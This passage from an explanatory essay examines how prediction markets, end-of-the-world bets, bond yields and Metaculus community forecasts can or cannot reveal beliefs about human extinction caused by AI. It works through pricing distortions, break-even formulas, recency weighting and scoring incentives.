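| Before 2100 | 14% | 814 | 4.2 million | 12 June 2026 |

Accrue puts a dollar sign in front of the volumes, but they are presumably in mana. At Manifold's 2022 rate of 100 mana to the dollar, trade in the 2100 question would come to about $42,000, not $4.2 million. Volume also counts every purchase and sale, so the amount at stake at any one time is smaller.

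The two June 2026 prices are consistent, because the later deadline has the higher price. Taken at face value, they give a 6.5% chance of extinction between 2040 and 2100 if humanity survives to 2040. The yearly risk would be about 0.6% until 2040 and 0.1% afterwards. Someone who expects most of the danger to come when AI first overtakes people might well believe that. The older prices are harder to accept, because they imply almost no risk between 2060 and 2150, while one of the two questions about 2030 had already reached 13%.

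Those two questions were about the same event by the same date, but they were priced at 5% and 13%. The user Martin Randall wrote the one at 5%, which resolves in the normal way. Yudkowsky wrote the other and planned to have it cancelled in 2027, before anybody could know the answer. A person who bought YES on his question could therefore enjoy a gain while still alive if the price rose, but under Manifold's present rules the cancellation would erase it. This difference in rewards may explain part of the gap, but people who share Yudkowsky's fears are also more likely to find and trade on a question he wrote, and the prices alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

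A plainer contradiction is that Manifold's question about extinction from any cause before 2030 had a lower probability than Randall's question about extinction from AI alone, although every extinction by AI is also an extinction. The creator of the any-cause question said in its comments that he was not surprised. He attributed the contradiction to people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general one, and added that a market's usual reward for accuracy is reversed for questions about extinction. The same tendency may also have affected the AI Impacts survey.

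In an ordinary market, traders could profit by correcting prices that make extinction from AI more likely than extinction from any cause. Suppose the any-cause question stands at 3% and the AI question at 5%. A trader can buy YES on any cause for 0.03 mana and NO on AI for 0.95, a total of 0.98, and at least one of the two shares is certain to pay one mana. Buying both would move the prices towards each other. But the YES share pays only if everyone is dead, so a trader who wants to spend her winnings will buy only NO on AI, if she is willing to wait for the payout. Nobody has a selfish reason to raise the any-cause price. Prices on extinction can therefore contradict one another for years, even when many people have noticed.

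### Sincere bets and weighted polls

All this assumes that traders want to end up with more mana, and Manifold's prices give some reason to doubt it. If humanity survives, a person who buys NO on the 2100 question at 0.86 will earn about 0.2% a year, and one who buys NO on the 2040 question at 0.92 will earn about 0.6%. A trader who required 5% a year would have bought neither. Loans make the purchase less costly, and some buyers may hope to resell, but others probably bought NO because they thought the price was too high and wanted to say so.

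The best defence of these markets is that they use play money. Mana buys nothing outside the site, so a user worried about extinction gives up very little by betting 20 mana on YES, as does an unworried user who responds by betting on NO. Manifold says that its traders compete for prestige and a sense of progress, and that play-money markets forecast well in other fields. One user, commenting on Manifold's new loan rules, wrote that he treats his balance as a record of how well he predicts and does not much mind whether it is 100,000 mana or a million.

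But traders who want a good record have the same reason to avoid YES as those who want mana, because a YES bet held to the deadline will count as a mistake in every future they live to see. The price can reflect honest beliefs only if traders care little about both their balance and their reputation, at least on this question. The market then lacks the rewards that were supposed to make it better than a survey.

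scrooge mcduck, in *scrooge mcduck's shortform*, a Manifold user who has written several questions on AI disasters, concludes that extinction prices are not very informative and "trade more like opinion polls". A reader replying to Kendiukhov called such markets "mana-weighted polls". The weights are strange ones. A user worth 121,000 mana can spend as much as 121 newcomers, and he may have earned it on rugby matches and video-game awards, which take up much of the list of questions by the creator of the 2040 market. Success on other topics might be a sign of good judgement, so this weighting has something to be said for it. But users can also buy mana or earn it by visiting every day. And when YES stands at 14%, it takes about six mana on NO to match one mana on YES, so a small group of worried users can hold off a much richer group that disagrees.

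Some questions attract so few traders that they hardly count even as polls. In March 2025, Manifold's question on whether AI would kill more than 5% of humans before 2030 stood at 5%, based on seven traders and 605 mana. A single new account could have supplied all the mana. Manifold claimed at the time that its forecasts were on average within four percentage points of the true probability. Even if that accuracy carried over from resolved questions to extinction, it would be too coarse to distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of 5%.

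### Real-money exchanges

People often suggest that betting real money would produce a better estimate of extinction risk. Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange, and traders on Polymarket use a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Astral Codex Ten describes today's real-money markets on world affairs as high-volume and minimally regulated.

The US law most relevant to an extinction contract dates from 2010. It allows the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, to block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity illegal under federal or state law if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The law does not list human extinction caused by AI. But a released virus and a nuclear war are among the more likely ways AI could cause it, so the commission could argue that the contract involves terrorism or war, and an exchange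 could argue that it concerns only the outcome. It is uncertain how far the commission would press its argument. In 2023 it blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, partly because it considered them gaming. Kalshi won in federal court the following year, and *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* reported that the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

If real-money extinction markets were legally permitted, a price on Polymarket or Kalshi would be harder to read as a belief than the one on Manifold, even with a thousand times the volume. A dollar contract on extinction by 2100 would still pay YES holders only when they were dead. With YES at 14%, NO holders would earn 0.2% a year, far less than government bonds usually pay. Wealthy traders, who correct mistaken prices on elections, would therefore have no reason to correct this one until YES came close to a dollar. The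 defence that mana is too unimportant to lie about would no longer apply either, because buyers expressing a sincere fear would give up money they could spend on something else.

If the pessimist is paid in advance, nobody has to collect after the end of the world. In a bet described on Econlib (2017), the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately.

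## Bets that pay before the end, and what interest rates imply

In return for Caplan's $100, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky could spend the $100 straight away, and Caplan is owed money only in a future where he or his heirs can use it.

Under the full terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, though he would probably be unable to collect.

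### The break-even probability

Suppose a pessimist receives *X* dollars now and owes *Y* dollars after *T* years, both in today's prices. She gives a probability *q* that the world will end before the debt falls due, so she expects to repay with probability 1 − *q*. Let *r* be the yearly real interest rate (the rate after inflation) at which she would swap money now for money later if she were sure to survive. Her expected repayment is then worth (1 − *q*)*Y*/(1 + *r*)^*T* today. She breaks even when that equals the *X* she received, which gives

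*q* = 1 − (*X*/*Y*)(1 + *r*)^*T*

Yudkowsky received $100 and owes $200 after about 13 years. At a real rate of 2%, his break-even probability is

1 − 0.5 × 1.02^13 = 35%

At an interest rate of about 2%, the bet was a good one for him if he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 above 35%. That threshold depends heavily on the interest rate, which is not part of the bet's terms. It is 50% at an interest rate of 0% and 17% at 4%. At 5.5% it is about zero, because $100 would grow to $200 in 13 years from interest alone.

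The formula also assumes that the pessimist spends the money on something she values before the end. If Yudkowsky had put his $100 in an account paying 2% above inflation, he would have $129 in 2030. He would owe $200 if humanity survived, and the $129 would be useless if it did not.

We can learn less about extinction risk from Caplan's side of the bet. If he would otherwise have invested the $100, his probability of extinction doesn't affect which option is better for him, and the same is true for someone buying NO shares on Manifold. He wrote that he saw the deal mainly as a bet on real interest rates staying below 5.5%, and that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause. If he would instead have spent the $100 at once, his accepting the bet implies that he put the risk below about 35%.

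Yudkowsky had another motive for betting. The bet's terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky did not want the world destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's excellent record of winning bets. That may be a joke, but someone who bets for publicity or luck might accept odds that his beliefs alone would not justify.

### Later bets

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet, made nine years after the first. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. With less than four years to run and a real interest rate of 2%, this bet breaks even at about a 46% probability that the world ends before then.

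Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024. An animal welfare donor gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports, and Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. That bet also breaks even at a probability of about 46%, and Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%. But he said his main aims were to show that he was serious and to get money to PauseAI while it could still make a difference. If he thought the donation might help prevent extinction, he could reasonably have accepted the bet at a much lower probability.

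Some bets about AI have much higher stakes but cover other events. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an August agreement in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000. They win if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Ignoring interest, they break even if their chance of winning is 20%. Neither side can collect if AI kills everyone first, so the odds are almost no evidence of what they think about extinction.

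### Default, borrowing and small stakes

The person who pays in advance has to trust the other bettor to repay. If Caplan had seen a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would default, the promised $200 would have been worth $160 on average, a return of 3.7% a year instead of 5.5%. Default is a particular worry in these bets because people who expect the world to end have little reason to save for the repayment.

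Securing the debt can defeat the purpose of the bet. To guarantee $200 in 2030 at 2% interest, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside $155 in 2017, which is more than he received. A house would be better security because the pessimist could keep living in it. However, Colbourn heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court would not enforce such a contract.

A pessimist who can get a bank loan may not need the bet. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at a real rate of 4%, he would owe $167 in 2030 instead of $200. He would repay neither debt if the world ended, so the loan is better for him whether he puts the probability of extinction at 1% or 99%. If both sides care only about money, they can agree on terms only when the pessimist's borrowing rate is higher than the return the optimist can earn elsewhere. The terms then depend on those two rates, and may have little to do with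 how much they disagree about extinction.

Colbourn had no steady income and said banks would not lend to him, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. His 2024 bet costs him 21% a year on top of inflation if he has to repay, and he seems to have accepted the higher rate for the publicity.

Stakes of $100 or $250 are also too small to make anyone think hard about their true probability. Even a large, well-secured bet would at best put limits on the beliefs of two people who sought each other out because they disagreed, and it could not show what a typical researcher or investor thinks.

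AI pessimists can take their view seriously without borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, although Caplan says they obviously would and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. Someone who gives extinction a 35% chance still has a 65% chance of having to repay the debts, and many pessimists would rather spend their time trying to prevent the disaster. But if enough people did expect the end, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise for everyone.

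### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to government bonds. People who expect to be dead in ten years have no reason to save for the eleventh. People who expect AI to make them rich have little reason to save either, because an extra dollar will matter less to them when they are rich than it does now. In both cases, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate to persuade anyone to lend. Economists call the simplest form of this relationship the Ramsey rule:

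*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

- *r* is the yearly real interest rate over some period.
- *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, both because they are impatient and because they may not be alive to see it.
- *σ* measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. When it is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.
- *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person.

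If impatience accounts for 1% a year, growth is 2% and *σ* is 1, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone came to believe that AI had a 2% chance of killing all humans each year, *ρ* would rise by about two points and the interest rate would rise to about 5%. Over thirty years, a 2% yearly risk compounds to a 45% chance of extinction.

The same calculation shows how much some familiar estimates of extinction risk would raise interest rates if all investors believed them and assumed the risk was spread evenly over the years.

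| Estimate of AI extinction risk | Yearly hazard, and rough rise in real interest rates |
|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022 tournament) | 0.005 percentage points |
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts, 2022 tournament) | 0.04 points |
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1.05 points |
| 35% within 13 years (Yudkowsky's break-even) | 3.3 points |

Ordinary events move bond yields much more than the first two figures would. In the blog post that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note that the US ten-year real rate rose more than 2.5 points in 2022, from below −1% in March to 1.6% at the end of the year. Bond yields therefore cannot settle the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts. They could reveal a risk as large as Hubinger's estimate only if we could separate its effect from everything else that affects interest rates.

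The prospect of a catastrophe short of extinction could have the opposite effect on interest rates. Most people who expect a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and wrecks the economy will expect to survive it, and they may save more to prepare. Chow and colleagues accept that such disasters probably lower real interest rates. If an investor feared both an AI catastrophe of this kind and extinction, the two fears could push rates in opposite directions.

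There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, savings and spending on education rose after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that Americans who feared nuclear war saved less. But Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on how the risk of human extinction affects interest rates, because nobody can measure how that risk has changed over time.

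### What the level of interest rates can rule out

Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021, and the US thirty-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) was unlikely for decades, or investors were making an enormous mistake. They estimated that correcting such a mistake could yield a profit of $1 trillion or more in US government bonds alone.

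Their argument works best against confident forecasts of explosive growth. If everyone were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 30% a year, the Ramsey rule would put the real interest rate at 31%, and real rates in their data have never exceeded 5%. The argument works less well against a 10% risk of extinction within a decade. With ordinary growth and impatience, the Ramsey rule already gives 3%, nearly twice the actual rate of 1.6%, even without any risk from AI. Something else must have been holding rates down, perhaps an ageing population or uncertainty about the future, and it could easily have offset the extra percentage point that the extinction risk would add.

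Uncertainty about growth can lower interest rates substantially, because people save more in case growth turns out badly. The reduction is roughly *σ*² × variance / 2. If *σ* is 2 and yearly growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the rate falls by two points, enough to cancel the increase from a 2% yearly extinction hazard.

High interest rates would be ambiguous too. In the earlier example, the rate would also reach 5% if there were no risk of extinction and growth doubled to 4%. Expecting to be too rich to need the money can lower the price a bondholder will accept as much as expecting to be dead. But growth does not always raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, and Chow and colleagues discuss a model in which AI keeps inventing goods so attractive that people never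 tire of extra money. Nobody knows whether that model describes our world, but if it does, growth would leave interest rates unchanged, while the risk of extinction would still raise them.

### How yields react to AI news

Since 2020, many estimates of the long-run US real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point. We would expect a rise of about that size if investors had adopted Hubinger's figure, but it could have many other causes. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI was responsible. They took four daily estimates of the long-run rate, based mostly on the prices of inflation-linked bonds, and added up the changes over three-day periods around important AI releases. If AI news had caused the rise, much of it should have occurred in these periods, but the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35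 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of it remained unexplained.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found a change in the same direction in a more detailed study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. With randomly chosen dates, changes this large appeared only about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on each side, but 13% of the time for a window of 30. Both percentages account for the many kinds of bond they tested.

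They then used Metaculus to separate good and bad news about AI progress. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. So interest rates went down when AI seemed to be advancing faster than expected, although the simplest theory predicts they should go up.

One explanation is that investors became less worried about extinction. In a simple model, each release would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points, or by 2.93 points over all 30 releases. Their estimate would have to have started at 2.93% or higher, which compounds to about 26% over ten years. It is hard to believe that bondholders were so worried, or so hopeful, when ChatGPT came out. It is also odd that faster progress would reassure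 them.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether a change in extinction risk alone could explain how bond prices moved around the releases. An ordinary Treasury bond pays a fixed number of dollars, while an inflation-linked one pays more if consumer prices rise, but both are worthless if everyone is dead. A change in extinction risk alone should therefore move both bonds' prices by the same proportion. But long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed as well, possibly expectations of inflation.

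Economists have proposed several other reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Lustig and Paron, suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default, which counts against this idea. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in his model the gains go mainly to owners of risky assets, while people who rely on safe bonds may end up poorer and want to save more. Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), showed that competition for wealth before AI takes over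 most work could raise one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, without any fear of extinction.

Yields fell around releases of AI models that companies kept under their own control and rose around releases of models anyone could download, according to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect the long-run real rate. Christensen and Rudebusch quote the governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise it, while the views of the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, imply a lower rate. Economists can hardly use a change in interest rates to estimate extinction risk when they cannot agree on whether AI raises or lowers rates.

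### Why a pessimist may leave no trace in bond prices

Extinction might be likely without affecting interest rates if few investors believe in it. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by wealth. If investors with 5% of the wealth believed the yearly chance of extinction was 2% and everyone else believed it was zero, real rates would rise by only about 0.1 points.

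Some very large investors seem to expect AI to transform the economy. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending is evidence that their managers expect growth, but not that they think extinction is unlikely, because nobody would be left to hold them accountable for the investment if humanity went extinct.

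A pessimist who thinks real interest rates are too low can borrow bonds, sell them, and buy them back at a lower price if rates rise. If the rate on a thirty-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at maturity rose from 1.6% to 3.6%, its price would fall by 44%. But like a trader who buys YES shares to resell, she profits only if other people become more frightened in time. If that took twenty years, she might run out of money first.

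She could instead borrow as much as possible and spend it. But most people cannot borrow for thirty years at close to the government's rate, and lenders want regular payments long before she expects the world to end. She can easily stop saving and sell her bonds, but pension funds and other investors who do not share her fears can buy them with hardly any effect on the price.

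## Reading a Metaculus community forecast

People whose trades are too small to move bond prices can still record their forecasts on Metaculus for free. Each forecaster sets a slider to the probability they believe, and the site combines the forecasts into a single figure, the community prediction. In October 2025, the community prediction for "Will humans go extinct before 2100?" was 1%, from about 1,800 forecasters.

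Other questions on the same site have implied a 12% chance that the world population will fall by at least 95% in the same period. Anyone quoting Metaculus on AI extinction risk needs to know how the site produces these figures and whether they can both be right.

### How the site combines forecasts

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest. Forecast number *n* gets a weight proportional to

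*w*(*n*) = *e*^√*n*

where *e* is about 2.718. The community prediction is the weighted median. To find it, list the forecasts from lowest to highest and add up their weights until the sum passes half of the total. The forecast that takes the sum past half is the community prediction.

Suppose five people have answered a question about extinction:

| Forecaster | Order | Forecast | Weight | Share of total weight |
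|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 (oldest) | 30% | 2.72 | 9.3% |
| Ben | 2 | 20% | 4.11 | 14.1% |
| Chloe | 3 | 5% | 5.65 | 19.3% |
| Dev | 4 | 2% | 7.39 | 25.3% |
| Eva | 5 (newest) | 1% | 9.36 | 32.0% |

Eva's forecast is the lowest and has 32.0% of the weight. Adding Dev's weight brings the total to 57.3%, which is more than half, so the community prediction is Dev's 2%. The unweighted median would be Chloe's 5%, and the mean would be 11.6%.

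Metaculus also lets people reaffirm a forecast by submitting the same number again. If Ana reaffirms her 30%, hers becomes the newest forecast and everyone else's moves down one place. Eva and Dev now have 44.6% of the weight between them, and adding Chloe's takes the total past half. The community prediction rises from 2% to 5%, even though no one has changed their forecast.

On a question with *N* forecasters, roughly √*N* of them have to forecast or update to change the result substantially. The newest 28 forecasts have half the weight when 468 people have answered, and the newest 57 do when 1,800 have. The number of forecasters displayed beside the extinction question is therefore a poor guide to how many opinions determine the 1%.

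These opinions are not independent either. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that early answers do not sway later ones. After that, newcomers see the prediction before they answer unless they have changed their settings. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says people could get decent scores just by copying it. The median on the extinction question was already 1% in July 2019, and many later forecasters will have seen a figure close to that before choosing their own.

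### Expired forecasts, bots and the old Metaculus Prediction

A forecast used to stay in place until its owner changed it or the question closed. In early 2025, Metaculus told users that they could now withdraw their forecasts, and its *News* lists "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal" on 18 June 2025. By default, a forecast now expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner updates or reaffirms it. Users get an email reminder and can change the percentage.

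The extinction question opened in November 2017 and closes in January 2100, so a forecast lasts a little over eight years. Someone who answered in 2019 and never returned could still be counted among the forecasters, but the recency weights mean that such old answers have almost no effect. Among 1,800 forecasts, the oldest has about a billionth of a billionth of the newest one's weight.

Metaculus leaves bots out of its aggregates by default, although it runs tournaments for them. If someone has chosen to include bots, readers can tell from a label in the sidebar.

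The site used to calculate a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good track records and corrected for poor calibration. Metaculus retired it in November 2024, and users can now see it only in the Aggregation Explorer tool. It was barely more accurate than the community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. But the two figures could differ widely on extinction questions, so it is worth checking which one an older article quotes as "Metaculus".

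### Why the scoring rule normally rewards honesty

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who gives an event probability *p* scores ln *p* if it happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. If she believes that its true probability is *q*, the score she expects is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

As *p* rises, this expected score changes at the rate *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The rate is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and negative when *p* is above *q*. Her expected score is therefore highest when she states the probability she believes, which makes this a proper scoring rule.

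Users see two rescaled versions of the log score. The Baseline score is zero for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% gets 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it does not, for an expected score of 28. Reporting 90% would lower her expected score to 21, and reporting 70% would lower it to 24. The Peer score compares her log score with the average of everyone else's. Her forecast cannot change their scores, so she still maximizes her expected score by reporting what she believes.

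Metaculus chose logarithmic scores partly because it wants to forecast rare events with serious consequences. These scores penalize overconfidence severely. Forecasts on yes-or-no questions must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, and someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance gains 99.9 Baseline points if it does not happen and loses 897 if it does.

### What a survivor can collect

Like a Manifold trader deciding whether to hold YES shares, a forecaster who cares only about scores she will live to see can ignore what happens if everyone dies. That removes the first half of the formula and leaves

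(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The expected score falls as *p* rises, whatever *q* is. The best-scoring forecast is therefore *p* = 0, or 0.1% on Metaculus, even for someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely. If humanity survived, a forecaster who honestly said 10% would get 85 Baseline points, and one who said 0.1% would get 99.9.

A Metaculus user recommended this strategy in a comment on the site and called the comment "pseudo humorous". In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one reader worried that people took such jokes seriously. Another estimated the chance that a given user would ever benefit. They put Metaculus's chance of still existing in 2100 at 6%, the user's chance of being alive at 1%, and the chance that a living user would still care at 15%. Multiplied together, these give about one in 10,000.

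At those odds, a forecaster gains about 0.0015 points by lying. The gain is probably even smaller, because Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, so a forecast that expires after 10% of that time earns only a tenth of the points. But honesty also earns almost nothing, since careful and careless forecasters alike must wait until 2100 for their scores, while Metaculus awards medals for accuracy every year. The temptation to lie is stronger on a question about extinction by 2030, because many users expect to be on the site then if they are alive.

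Metaculus advises forecasters to "predict exactly what you believe" on any question, with no exception for extinction. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* similarly describes the scores as a way to encourage people to forecast their true beliefs. That works when a forecaster can collect the score for either outcome. Nobody could collect a score after extinction, so on those questions Metaculus has to rely on people wanting to be truthful.

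Many forecasters choose the minimum or close to it. In a January 2025 copy of the extinction question on Metaculus, the middle half of the weighted forecasts ran from 0.1% to 8%, so at least a quarter of the weight was on answers at about the lowest probability the site allows. Some of these forecasters may have been joking or hoping for points, but others may have sincerely believed the risk was one in 10,000 and been unable to enter it.

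Read strictly, Metaculus's rules would also rule out the extinction question, because only administrators can resolve questions and they could not resolve this one "yes" after human extinction. They are supposed to annul any question without a clear way to resolve it both "yes" and "no".

### Thresholds that leave survivors

A question about a smaller disaster gives forecasters a better reason to be honest, because some of them will be alive if it happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks she has a chance *s* of surviving the event and would still care about her score. Assume that she will certainly be around to collect if the event does not happen. The score she can expect to collect is

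*qs* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

and her best answer is

*p* = *qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*)

If she believes the event has a 10% chance, her best answer depends on how many people it would kill:

| Event | Her chance of surviving it | Answer that maximises her score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of humans die | 90% | 9.1% |
| 95% of humans die | 5% | 0.6% |
| Everyone dies | 0% | 0.1%, the lowest allowed |

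A threshold of 10% almost removes the problem, but at 95% the problem is nearly as severe as in a question about extinction. Even 5% overstates a forecaster's chance of seeing their score, because few survivors of such a disaster would be able or willing to check it.

### Multiplying out the Ragnarök series

The Ragnarök questions define a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years, and near-extinction as a fall of at least 95% within 25 years. Tamay created the series in October 2018 to cover AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change and nanotechnology, and later questions added natural pandemics and other causes.

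The series has no single question about near-extinction by AI, so readers have to combine the answers to three questions. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) covers whether there will be a catastrophe at all. The other two cover whether AI would be the cause and how far the population would then fall. The latest figures with a reliable date are as follows.

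| Question | Community prediction | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, by 2100? | 33% | 413 | October 2025 |
| If a global catastrophe occurs, will an AI failure be the cause? | 25% | 468 | June 2026 |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the population by at least 95%? | 22% | Not shown | August 2025 |

The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is then

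0.33 × 0.25 = 8.3%

and the chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity is

0.33 × 0.25 × 0.22 = 1.8%

All three figures are older than the public alarm of September 2026, and forecasters may have changed their minds since.

The last two questions give forecasters little incentive to think hard. When the condition of a conditional question turns out to be false, Metaculus annuls the question and does not score it. If it treats the Ragnarök series the same way, then by the site's figures, forecasters on the near-extinction question have a 92% chance of never receiving a score.

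### Old copies with recent dates

The community prediction on near-extinction after an AI catastrophe has fallen sharply, so using an old copy of the page can greatly change the result. One copy saved in October 2025 shows 68%, but its news stories are from October 2024, so the page had evidently not been refreshed for a year. Combining that 68% with the latest forecasts on the other two questions would give a 5.6% chance of near-extinction by AI, three times the current figure.

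The number of forecasters is a better guide to a copy's age, because it normally rises over time. The copies of two Ragnarök questions on Metaculus can be put in order this way:

| Question | Forecasters | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Would an AI catastrophe reduce the population by at least 95%? | 226 | 68% |
| | 230 | 57% |
| | 241 | 45% |
| Would an AI failure be the cause of a global catastrophe? | 368 | 35% |
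| | 384 | 30% |
| | 410 | 28% |
| | 468 | 25% |

The forecaster count can also help date a copy of the page when nothing else on it does. One copy of Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) has a storage date of November 2025 but shows only 394 forecasters, so it must be older than the August 2025 copy, which shows 398.

The median fell from 68% to 45% as the number of forecasters rose from 226 to 241. The newest 15 of 241 forecasts have 41% of the weight, and some earlier forecasters may also have updated. Opinions were also unusually far apart. When the community prediction was 45%, a quarter of the weight was on answers of 13% or less and another quarter on answers of 86% or more. With so few answers in the middle, a small shift in weight could move the median a long way. The change is therefore weak evidence that forecasters in general had become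 more optimistic.

### Can the extinction questions both be right?

The current 1.8% for near-extinction by AI is compatible with the 1% for extinction from any cause, since some disasters would leave survivors. The gap used to be much wider. In October 2024, the three Ragnarök answers were 30%, 37% and 68%, which multiply to 7.5%, while the direct question on extinction was at 1% three months later.

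*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post from July 2025, found an even wider gap, between a direct prediction of 0.3% and a 12.16% chance of near-extinction from all causes, which its author had calculated from the Ragnarök community predictions. The same calculation with the old Metaculus Prediction gave 3.66%. That equals the total of the near-extinction figures Tamay published in September 2023, so it was almost two years old when the post made the comparison, and the 12.16% may have been just as old.

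#### Different events

The Metaculus question *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million?* had a community prediction of 30% when 36 people had answered. By October 2025 it was 22%, from 44 forecasters. The 400 million threshold is 5% of today's population. Multiplying 22% by the current 1.8% forecast for near-extinction caused by AI gives a 0.4% chance of extinction by AI, which is well below the 1% forecast for extinction from all causes.

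The same adjustment does not remove the older gaps. Multiplying the 7.5% from October 2024 by 30% gives 2.3%, more than twice the direct answer. The 12.16% becomes 3.6%, twelve times the 0.3% in the forum post. The 12.16% and 0.3% would be consistent only if near-extinction had a 2.5% chance of leading to extinction, and forecasters put that chance about ten times higher.

Even the current agreement depends on applying the 22%, which covers a population collapse from any cause, to a collapse caused by AI. An AI system that had deliberately killed 95% of people might be much more likely to kill the rest than a nuclear war would be. If the chance of it doing so were above 55%, the Ragnarök figures would again imply more than 1%.

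The 2100 deadline makes little difference, even though the last deaths could come later. Metaculus asked when the last human would die if AI caused extinction before 2300, and the median answer was 2046. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 75% chance that this death would come before about 2086.

#### Different forecasters

About 1,800 people had answered the direct extinction question in October 2025, compared with 413 on the catastrophe question and 44 on what would happen after a collapse. People who seek out an obscure question about the end of the world may be more worried than those who answer a famous one. The forum post also quotes a forecaster who thought that one of their comments had shifted the community's estimates by about 10%. Because recent predictions get more weight, a comment that persuades a few dozen readers could easily cause a shift of that size.

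If different groups of people answer different questions, the medians can contradict each other even when every forecaster is consistent. Metaculus can put related questions on one page to help forecasters keep their answers consistent, but the Ragnarök questions have separate pages. The best test would be whether each person who answered all the questions gave consistent answers, which can't be checked from the medians.

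#### Overlapping catastrophes

One disaster can fit several causes in the Ragnarök series, and at one time the shares for the separate causes added up to 150%. Adding the risks from all causes would then count some disasters twice. This double counting can explain very little of the gap, because AI alone accounted for 3.39 of the 3.66 percentage points of near-extinction risk in September 2023.

There could also be more than one catastrophe before 2100. If a nuclear war in 2030 killed a tenth of humanity and an AI disaster followed in 2060, a question about only the cause of the first catastrophe would leave out the second. This omission would make the Ragnarök estimate too low, so it cannot explain why the estimate was higher than the direct answer.

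#### Multiplied medians

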